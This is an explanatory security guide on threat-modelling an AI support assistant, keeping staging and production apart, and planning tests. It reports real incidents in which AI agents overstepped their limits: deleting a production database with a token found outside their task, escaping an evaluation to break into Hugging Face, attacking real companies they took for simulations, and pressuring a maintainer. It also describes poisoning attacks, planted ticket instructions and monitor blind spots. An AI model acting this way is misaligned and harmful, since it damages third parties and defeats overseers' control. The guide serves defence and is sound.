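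The effect can also depend on wording unrelated to the trait. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student model named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty system prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for more complex biases.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect required the teacher and student to come from the same original model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) has since reported transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, in tests on models that had not yet had chat training.

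In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), teacher models passed on more than preferences to the student models trained on their outputs. One student's letter-counting score rose from 27% to 60% after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Another learned part of a backdoor from number sequences, answering in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name and none with a male name. A third tried to cheat in 58% of chess games, compared with 11% before training. The backdoor and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. A company that buys text from a provider would not usually have those probabilities.

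In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a poisoning attack that uses ordinary text. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. However, Feng and colleagues note that people and LLM judges can often find traces of the preference in such data. None of these experiments used support tickets. The shop would be most exposed if it trained a small adapter on text from a closely related model.

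### The generator as part of the map

The generator connects production to staging, so it needs more than one box on the map.

| Part of the generator | What an intruder could gain | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | Real tickets, and the credential that reads them | Export a small sample once, then revoke the credential |
| Model API | Real tickets in prompts and logs | Use a separate key and don't log the prompts |
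| Prompts and templates | Control over every new record | Review changes as carefully as changes to code |
| Output store | A way to put text into the staging document store | Check each batch before staging can read it |

The seed data also gives outsiders a route into staging. An attacker can file a production ticket that contains a hidden instruction and wait for the shop to sample it. The LLM that writes the synthetic tickets may follow the instruction or copy it into a new ticket, and the staging assistant may later retrieve the result. If the shop samples 500 of its 50,000 tickets, one malicious ticket has a 1% chance of being sampled. An attacker who files 100 such tickets has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the sample.

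The shop could avoid this by keeping real tickets out of the generator's input. Mitchell and colleagues wrote their canaries this way, with a prompt that described the kind of company, the period and some likely topics but included none of the private emails. The shop's prompt could describe its products and common complaints. The generator would then need no access to production, and customers could not plant text in its prompt.

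The LLM might still repeat something about a real person from its own training data, but this is harder for an attacker to confirm. The best membership attack in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers LLMs' own training data, had an AUC of only 0.68.

### Checking generated data

No single check finds both copied records and planted instructions.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
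|---|---|---|
| Search for real names, addresses and order numbers | Exact copies of personal details | A paraphrased story |
| Compare each record with the most similar seed records | Close copies and some paraphrases | Small influences spread over many records |
| Plant canaries in the seed data and attack the output | Leakage that no single record shows | Leakage that a better attack would find |
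| Count repeated sentences | Poison that recurs in the same words | A single planted instruction |
| Run each ticket through the assistant with mock plugins | Text that triggers an unexpected plugin call | Instructions that wait for a particular question |

The first two checks can give false reassurance. In the experiments by Meeus and colleagues, the typical four-word sequence from a canary did not appear in the synthetic data, yet the attack could still often identify which canaries the generator had been trained on. The shop can also easily add an invented email address to one seed ticket. If the address turns up in staging, the generator is copying, but its absence is only weak evidence against copying because one address is a very small sample.

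Canaries can also degrade the data. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of the training emails with canaries to get clear measurements, but they recommend using fewer in practice. They also stress that a good audit result is often not enough to show that a model is private.

After the checks, the shop can sign the approved dataset so that staging rejects altered versions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists signing among the defences against poisoned data, along with removing duplicates and recording where data came from. Like a package's hash, a signature doesn't help if the data was poisoned before it was signed.

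Reading the data may not reveal a subliminal trait, so anyone who trains a model on it also needs to test the model before and after training. Feng and colleagues recommend asking about a preference directly and setting everyday tasks, such as writing a short story. When asked for a favourite animal, many of their student models answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but they mentioned the expected animal in other answers. However, a tester has to guess which traits to look for and could easily miss an unexpected one.

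### Faults that artificial data can hide

A synthetic dataset that reveals nothing about customers can still mislead testers. Records generated by rules are usually too tidy. Real customers paste in long email threads, switch languages mid-sentence and leave required fields empty. If every test ticket is two polite sentences, testers won't discover that a long one pushes the shop's instructions out of the prompt.

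Links between synthetic records can also be broken. Suppose the generator produces an order number that isn't in the staging database. A tester plants a malicious ticket, the assistant requests a refund, and the refund plugin rejects the request because it can't find the order. The tester concludes that the ownership check works, but the plugin never checked who owned the order.

Synthetic data can hide a privacy fault when the invented customers look alike. If a template gives hundreds of customers the same address, a tester won't notice when the assistant shows one customer another's details. Giving each customer a unique phrase, such as an unusual street name, makes the leak easy to spot.

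Synthetic tickets can also make a filter look better than it is. LLM-written complaints may be calmer and more uniform than real ones, so a test may not show how many real complaints the filter would block. A planted ticket may succeed more often in a small test data store than it would in production.

The shop can reduce these differences without copying anyone's words. It can measure how long its production tickets are, which languages they use, how often each field is empty and how many tickets a typical customer files, then generate test records with the same proportions. Counts for very small groups need care, since a table showing one injury claim from one village could still identify Maria.

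## How does a problem in a test environment reach real systems?

Someone who breaks into the shop's staging environment may be able to reach real customers' data, even if every customer in staging is invented. Five things can connect a test environment to production: shared credentials, open network routes, shared services, artefacts that move from test to production, and people or AI agents who mistake one environment for the other.

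### The five bridges in the example deployment

| Bridge | Where it is in the shop | What an intruder in staging could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | The staging ticket-system token also works in production | Read real tickets |
| Open network route | Staging machines can connect to the production database | Try passwords and known flaws on it |
| Shared service | Staging and production use the same gateway | Take over the gateway, then read or change production traffic |
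| Promoted artefact | The shop copies code, prompts and search indexes to production after testing them | Alter one before the shop copies it |
| Mistaken environment | Developers and their coding agents work on both copies from the same computers | Trick one of them into changing production |

An intruder who steals the ticket-system token also needs a network route to the production ticket system, so the shop can block this path by removing either the token or the route. Blocking the route doesn't work for services that anyone on the internet can contact, such as the payment company's. If an intruder copies a real payment key to another computer, a firewall around staging can't stop them from using it there.

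Shared services are easy to overlook as a route between environments. On the shop's data-flow diagram, staging and production each connect to the gateway, but no arrow runs directly between them. The attack graph should include an arrow from staging to production, because an intruder can go from staging to the gateway and from there to production. The same applies to a log store, login system or package store that serves both.

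An artefact is anything the shop tests in staging and then puts into production, such as code, a prompt, an index or a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The shop can't avoid copying artefacts into production, because staging exists to approve them for use there. An intruder could add an instruction to the staging prompt to accept any order number, then wait for the shop to copy it. If no test covers that case, the altered prompt will pass. Altered weights are harder to spot, because nobody can look for a backdoor by reading them. Copying an index also copies any tickets an intruder has planted in it.

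Building the production copy from reviewed sources is safer than accepting files from a staging machine. The shop can keep code and prompts in a repository where a second person approves each change, and build the production index from documents approved for production. It can't rebuild a model's weights as easily, but it can record their hash when training ends and have production reject any file with a different hash. Staging then never needs permission to write to production.

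A developer with two similar windows open may clear the production database instead of the staging one. An attacker could cause the same damage by changing a staging configuration file to point to the production database. The next test that deletes its old records would then delete real orders, if its password allowed deletions in production. A coloured banner helps people notice which environment they are in, but a password that works only in staging protects the orders even if people miss the banner.

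### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

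The agent was working on a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Railway accepted the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

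The credential was a Railway API token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing custom web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production storage. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, calls it a broadly scoped API token. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* describes a token that the company hadn't realised would allow such access. This token was separate from the staging credential whose mismatch had started the incident.

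The Verge advises caution about details that come from the agent's own explanation. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so the "confession" in Crane's title is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token's permissions are easier to establish than the agent's reasons.

This was an accident, but an attacker could use the same path. Anyone who could run commands on the machine could have found the token and made the same request. Someone who could plant text for the agent to read might have got the agent to make the request for them.

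At first, PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored the lost data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere and added safeguards, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The shop should keep at least one recent backup that no credential on its ordinary machines can delete.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

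In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full abilities.

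The test machines had no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a shared package service that OpenAI ran internally and that fetched packages from the internet for them. From 8 July, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet.

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used them together with flaws in the platform. According to OpenAI's later technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on several other services and stored stolen data on one of them.

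Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not identify the system's owner. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model on its own servers. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

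OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its test environment. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which helped connect the two cases.

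Earlier warnings had begun in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. An internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed a login that many test runs had shared. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

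One agent also replaced a container image in Artifactory's cache with its own version. Any test machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In the shop, if staging and production shared an image cache, production could run an image replaced from staging, even if staging had no permission to change production directly.

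Cleaning up after the first agents was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running a different model found secrets left by the earlier activity in a readable part of the cache and used them to regain administrator access. If a test environment keeps files between runs, access gained in one run can therefore carry over to the next.

### Claude models in an environment that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The incidents occurred in test environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models.

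Each model had a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models could reach the internet through an ordinary network route, so they didn't have to break out of anything.

The first search missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

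| Model | What it reached | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real but continued in all four runs |
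| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious Python package, then a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's application and cloud account, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it decided that the target was real |

The Mythos 5 case shows how a test can harm people unconnected to it. The model uploaded its package to PyPI because it expected a fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. One of the 15 machines that ran it belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

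When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time either, and it discovered the January incident about seven months later.

### The UK AI Security Institute's deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, was the third organisation to report such behaviour. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to those of a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

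The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Many of the actions were connected, so they don't amount to 19 separate attacks.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Using several invented identities, it pressed the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

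The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents' actions during the evaluation.

Unlike OpenAI's models, the agents did not break out of the institute's test environment or attack the institute's systems. The isolation protected the institute, but it was not meant to protect anyone on the internet.

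### Operational failure or model behaviour?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in the test setup rather than the model's behavior. Claude had repeatedly referred to the systems it attacked as simulated, and Anthropic had accepted that Claude believed this.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did little to change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual results without the earlier conversation, recognised them as real much more often. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways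 that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped, but that may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

OpenAI blames both its controls and its models. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The research model had also been rewarded in training for finding unintended ways around obstacles. The UK institute found that some of its prompts had wrongly made the task look impossible to complete within the set limits. But agents also overstepped the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so seemingly impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

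Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been closed as intended. If so, the open connection was a necessary cause, and the easiest one to remove. But an operational failure can't fully explain the other two cases, because OpenAI's models found a way out of an environment without direct internet access, and the institute's models misused a connection they were allowed to have.

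Better-behaved models would reduce the danger, but isolation has to work even when a model behaves badly. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so they could behave better or worse on the real internet.

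All these models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with its production software and instructions. The shop therefore has less reason to worry about its support assistant than about any AI agent its red team uses to attack staging.

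### What the organisations changed

OpenAI is limiting outbound access from its research machines to a short list of approved destinations. It now puts two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk tests and bars them from the internet, even through shared services. The only exception is a controlled service that supplies stored web content for certain tests. When a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

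Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since August, Anthropic has required its own staff and outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the keys stored outside the environment. Before every evaluation, evaluators have to verify this setup and confirm that the task has a solution. They also have to state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain useful if someone has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may make real systems look simulated.

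The UK institute now requires its evaluators to justify internet access for each test. It is also building narrower network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

These changes mostly concerned cybersecurity tests, but ordinary tests can affect real systems too. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The test used live websites, and one had a form that sent submissions to the police. Nobody had asked the model to attack anything, and no isolation had failed.

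On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four types of unintended action, some on US government websites. Claude had exploited a simple flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or payment, and got around limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic judged that the effects were minimal and the behaviour was much less severe than in the four earlier incidents.

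Anthropic then suspended live web access in its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This goes further than the August rules, which allowed exceptions and covered only cybersecurity tests. The suspension should prevent another false tip from an evaluation, but tests that use only stored copies of web pages can't show how a model handles the changing, untidy web. Some of the October cases also came from employees' everyday use of Claude, which the suspension does not cover.

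### Which controls would have helped?

The table gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of whether each control would probably have prevented the harm.

| Control | PocketOS | OpenAI | Claude's four incidents | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for test and production | Yes, if no production token was within reach | No, but it could have slowed the agents | No | No |
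| Short-lived credentials | Probably | Partly | Partly | No |
| Default-deny outbound rules | Probably not | Only if they also covered shared services | Yes | Partly |
| Independent check of isolation | Yes, if it included the token's permissions | Perhaps | Yes | No, because access was deliberate |

**Separate accounts** give staging and production their own logins, storage and permissions at each supplier. If PocketOS had kept production in a separate account, a staging token couldn't have deleted the database. But separation fails if someone leaves a production token in a file that a staging agent can read, so the shop also has to search its staging machines for such tokens. In the earlier calculation, giving staging its own ticket-system token cut an intruder's chance of reaching production by 90%.

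Separating a test environment from its owner's systems protects the owner more than anyone else. Anthropic's evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customers' data, but this did not protect the organisations that Claude attacked. OpenAI removed the login its test runs shared, but the agents soon found another way to use Artifactory.

**Short-lived credentials** give an intruder less chance of finding one that still works. PocketOS needed its token only when it changed a web domain, so a token that expired an hour later would probably have been useless to the agent. Some of the credentials OpenAI's agents used had been exposed in public and still worked, but OpenAI couldn't have prevented that because the credentials belonged to other organisations' users.

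Credentials need narrow permissions even when they expire quickly. A one-hour token lasts long enough for a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the PocketOS token should never have been able to delete storage. Expiry also does little against an intruder who controls the service that issues credentials. OpenAI's agents gained this control over Artifactory and could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them.

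**Default-deny outbound rules** block all outbound connections except those to approved destinations. On Irregular's test machines, they would have stopped all four Claude incidents, even though everyone involved had misunderstood the setup. They might not have protected PocketOS. An agent that manages staging at Railway needs to contact Railway, and a rule based on destinations would allow both a request to restart a test server and a request to delete the production database.

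OpenAI's case shows that approving a destination safely requires checking what that destination can contact. The shop's lab allows its red-team machine to reach an internal package store. If the store can fetch files from the internet on request, a flaw in it could give the red-team machine internet access. The shop can avoid this by having a separate machine download approved packages and copy them to the store, so the store needs no internet connection.

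Some tests need internet access. The UK institute's agents had to download tools, but they didn't need to create accounts or send messages. A filter that allowed downloads and blocked everything else would have prevented much of the harmful activity. The filter would have to inspect each request, because the same website may offer both a tool to download and a form for contacting its author.

**Independent checks** test whether the isolation works in practice. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and a single attempt to load a public webpage from a test machine would have revealed it. Someone who didn't build the environment should do the checking, because the builder is likely to repeat the assumptions that caused the fault. In the shop, the checks could run as follows:

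1. From a staging machine, try to contact the production database, the production ticket system and an outside server that the shop owns. Every attempt should fail.
2. Ask each service that staging may use, including the package store and the gateway, to fetch a page from that outside server. These requests should fail too.
3. Present each staging credential to the matching production service, with a harmless request to read one test record. Production should refuse it.
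4. Open one route on purpose and repeat the first step, to confirm that the check can detect a fault.

The shop should repeat the first three steps before every test and after any change to the network. They are much more reliable than looking for damage afterwards. The three incidents that Anthropic found in its first search involved six of 141,006 runs. If staff had read a random 1% of the transcripts, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A 10% sample would still have missed all six more than half the time. But staff could have found the open connection whether or not a model had used it.

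These checks cover only the routes that someone has thought of. The flaw in Artifactory was unknown, so an ordinary connection test could have passed on the morning the agents got out. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model look for a way out before the real test begins. This trial should be closely supervised and have no internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. If the model finds a way out, it should stop and report it. OpenAI is developing similar automated tests. A failed escape attempt is still only limited evidence that the environment is secure, since a later model or a longer run may succeed.

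The shop also needs monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A record of outbound connections, kept on a separate system, would have shown traffic to real addresses regardless of what the model wrote.

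Someone also has to act on the alert. OpenAI's responders traced the June activity to an evaluation and let the run continue, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The shop could decide in advance that any unexpected connection from staging to production or the internet ends the test, so the person on duty doesn't have to judge whether it looks serious.

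## How is a security assessment planned from the map?

The map contains many guesses. An analyst may believe that the refund plugin checks who owns an order, or that production rejects the staging token, without anyone having tried. A security assessment tests the most important of these beliefs on the running system, usually in this order:

1. Get written permission from everyone whose systems the tests will touch.
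2. List the parts, credentials and data.
3. Check the map against the live configuration and traffic.
4. Choose which attack paths to test.
5. Define each test, the conditions for stopping it and the clean-up.
6. Report the results, fix the faults and test again.

### Permission to test

The written permission should name the testers, the dates, the methods they may use and a person who can stop the test at any hour. It should also list the exact accounts and network addresses they may attack. A company name isn't precise enough, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of an evaluation.

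The shop's managers can authorize tests only on systems the shop controls. The model provider, the payment company and any company hosting the shop's servers have their own terms. If those terms clearly allow the planned tests, the shop can keep a dated copy. If they don't, it has to ask in writing and wait for an answer. A provider that suddenly receives hundreds of hostile prompts may suspend the account, and if production uses the same account, the real assistant will stop working too.

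Permission to test a plugin doesn't cover the service behind it. The shop can check whether its refund plugin rejects a refund request for another customer's order, but it needs the payment company's consent before trying to break into that company's test service.

Testers may also come across personal data, especially in production logs. The permission should state which real records they may open and whom to tell if they see other records by accident.

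### Listing parts, credentials and data

The data-flow diagram shows the shop's parts, and the inventory adds who runs each part, which version is running and who can change it. For systems that use agents, OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, recommends listing every outside source of input, including retrieved documents and tool outputs. For a document store, this means listing every way text gets in. The shop's production store receives tickets from a web form, but it may also receive emails or contain pages that someone imported from an old help site and forgot about.

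Each credential needs its own entry in the inventory. The entry for the ticket-system token would record where copies are kept, what the token allows, which environments accept it, when it expires and who can revoke it. The inventory should identify the token by a label or hash rather than by its value, because a list of working credentials would be valuable to an attacker. For each data store, the inventory records whether the contents are real or synthetic and where they came from.

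### Checking the map against the live system

The analyst should read settings from the running machines and cloud accounts, because a configuration file in the code repository may be out of date if someone has changed a setting by hand. Network records then show which connections the parts use.

If a connection appears in the traffic but not on the map, such as one that sends every prompt to a monitoring service, the map is incomplete. If the firewall allows a connection that nobody has used for months, the shop should usually close it, after checking that no yearly job needs it. If traffic gets through despite settings that appear to forbid it, either the analyst has read the wrong settings or someone has found a way around them.

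Traffic records can't show what an unused credential could do. The staging token may work in production even if nobody has ever sent it there, so the analyst has to check the production system's list of accepted tokens and later try the token.

The analyst can trace where text goes by filing a staging ticket that contains a harmless invented phrase, such as "violet kettle 7301", and searching for the phrase an hour later. It should appear in the staging database, the document store and the logs. If it also appears in a sales-analysis tool, the map is missing a connection. OWASP recommends a similar check before any attack through retrieval. Testers first confirm that the search returns their document, then test whether the model acts on it.

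### Choosing paths and setting limits

The ranking of attack paths suggests an order for the tests, but a test is most useful when its result could change a decision. Separating the staging and production tokens was the best fix across all plausible probabilities, so the shop can do that immediately and test it afterwards. It is worth running more trials to estimate how likely the assistant is to reveal a secret, because the choice between two other fixes depended on that probability. Every trust boundary should still get at least one test, since the ranking is based on guesses.

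Before a test begins, the testers and the system's owners agree on the events that will end it. For the shop, these could be:

- a connection to an address outside the agreed list;
- a real customer's details in a result;
- a refund request to the live payment service;
- spending above the limit for the test;
- signs that a real intruder is on the staging system.

The person on duty needs a quick way to stop everything, such as a command that revokes the testers' keys and cuts off the red-team machine. The team should try it before the first attack. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also recommends fast ways to block or terminate an agent. It is voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on training and evaluating highly capable AI agents.

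The guidance is useful if the shop's red team uses AI agents to find attacks. It recommends telling an agent its scope and rules, limiting its network access to a strict allowlist where possible, and giving it only the access it needs. It also advises using AI for red-teaming only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. They exclude actions caused mainly by prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction. The shop needs to plan for both control incidents, which would include a red-team agent straying onto the internet, and prompt injection, such as a support assistant following instructions planted in a ticket.

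Testers should also plan the clean-up by listing everything a test will create, such as tickets, accounts, keys and memory notes, and putting the same tag in each item where they can. After saving the evidence, they delete the items, revoke the keys and search for the tag. OWASP recommends checking that deleted documents are also gone from the search index and any cache. The shop can avoid much of this work if it is able to test on a temporary copy of staging and destroy the copy afterwards.

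### A test plan for the shop

The plan has one row for each link. A and B are invented customers, each with an order and a ticket in staging.

| Link | Question | Starting access | Safe test | Evidence of failure | Owner of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to application | Can A open B's conversation? | A's login | Request B's conversation by its number | The application returns it | Application team |
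| Red-team machine to gateway | Can a tester act as an administrator? | Tester's gateway key | Ask to view the gateway's settings | The gateway returns them | Gateway team |
| Gateway to model provider | Can a caller redirect the provider's key? | Ordinary key for a lab copy of the gateway, which holds a dummy provider key | Ask the gateway to forward a request to a server the shop owns | The server receives the dummy key | Gateway team |
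| Model to application | Does the application check the model's output? | Control of a mock model API | Return a request for a £10,000 refund | The application passes it on | Application team |
| Document store to prompt | Can a planted ticket trigger a refund? | Logins for A and B | File a tagged ticket as A, then ask about a kettle as B, many times | The model requests a refund of A's order | Application team |
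| Application to document store | Can A retrieve B's ticket? | A's identity at the search interface | Search for a phrase found only in B's ticket | The search returns the ticket | Search team |
| Application to customer database | Do row-level rules apply to the assistant's role? | The assistant's database role, with A's identity | Read one of B's orders | The database returns it | Database administrator |
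| Application to ticket plugin | Is the token read-only? | Ticket plugin's token | Try to edit a tagged ticket | The ticket changes | Ticket-system administrator |
| Application to refund plugin | Does the plugin check who owns an order? | The application's staging token and A's identity | Request a refund of B's order | The plugin accepts the request | Payments team |
| Refund plugin to payment company | Does staging use the test service? | Read access to the plugin's settings | Check the address and the account behind the key | Either one is live | Payments team |
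| Synthetic data source to staging | Do details from real tickets survive? | Write access to the seed data | Add an invented ticket with several unusual details | The details appear in the output | Data team |
| Application to logs | Does the software remove credentials? | A's login | Paste a fake key into the chat | The log contains the whole key | Platform team |
| Staging to production ticket system | Does production reject the staging token? | Staging token | Try to read one test record, under supervision | Production returns the record | Ticket-system administrator |

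In a real plan, the last column should contain a person's name, because a team can easily assume that another team is dealing with a fault. The last test touches production, so it needs its own line in the written permission. The gateway test uses a lab copy because customers depend on the shared gateway.

### Calling the plugin without the model

Several tests in the plan leave the model out. If testers attack the refund plugin only through the chat, the model may decline every time, so the plugin would never receive a request and the testers could wrongly conclude that it checks ownership. OWASP therefore recommends sending crafted requests straight to the software that controls access, and warns that a rule written only in the system prompt isn't enforced against injection.

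For the refund plugin, a tester would use the application's staging token and customer A's identity to make these calls:

| Request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Refund A's order at the price A paid | Accept |
| Refund B's order | Refuse |
| Refund A's order for more than A paid | Refuse |
| Refund an order that A has already had refunded | Refuse |
| Send two full refunds of one order at the same moment | Accept only one |
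| Refund A's order without proof of the customer's identity | Refuse |

The first request is a control, so if the plugin rejects it, the other rejections prove nothing. The fifth tests for a timing fault in which the plugin checks both requests before recording either refund, so it needs several attempts. The others exercise ordinary code that should give the same result each time, so running them once after every change is usually enough.

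These calls don't show whether the application sends the plugin the right identity. A full test with a mock model checks this. The tester logs in as A, and the mock requests a refund of B's order. The plugin should receive A's identity and refuse the refund.

The document store needs the same test. If a search returns B's ticket to A, OWASP counts the test as failed even if the model does not repeat the ticket, because the data has already crossed the boundary.

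### How many times should a test be repeated?

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. OWASP asks testers to run attacks several times and report how often they worked, but its procedure doesn't specify the number of runs.

Suppose an attack works with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it fails in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 60 failures in 60 trials, a tester can calculate the value of p at which such a result would occur only 5% of the time:

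(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

After 60 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9%. A higher true rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

A series of 60 trials can easily miss an attack that rarely succeeds. If an attack works 2% of the time, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70, so about three in ten such series would record no successes.

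| Trials | 95% upper bound if no trial succeeds | Chance of seeing a 2% attack succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 70% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.8% |

Attackers can repeat an attack too. Sixty failed attempts in testing are compatible with a success rate of 4.9%, and at that rate an attacker who made another 60 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successful attacks therefore doesn't make up for a missing check in the refund plugin. OWASP also warns against dismissing a serious outcome only because it was rare in testing.

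Testers should count only the trials in which the attack reached the part under test. If the search returned the planted ticket in only 20 of 60 trials and the model never acted on it, the upper bound on the attack's success rate against the model is 14%. Testers should separately record how often the search returned the ticket, how often the model requested a refund, and how often the plugin accepted the request. Software can detect a refund request more reliably than it can judge from the assistant's reply whether an attack worked.

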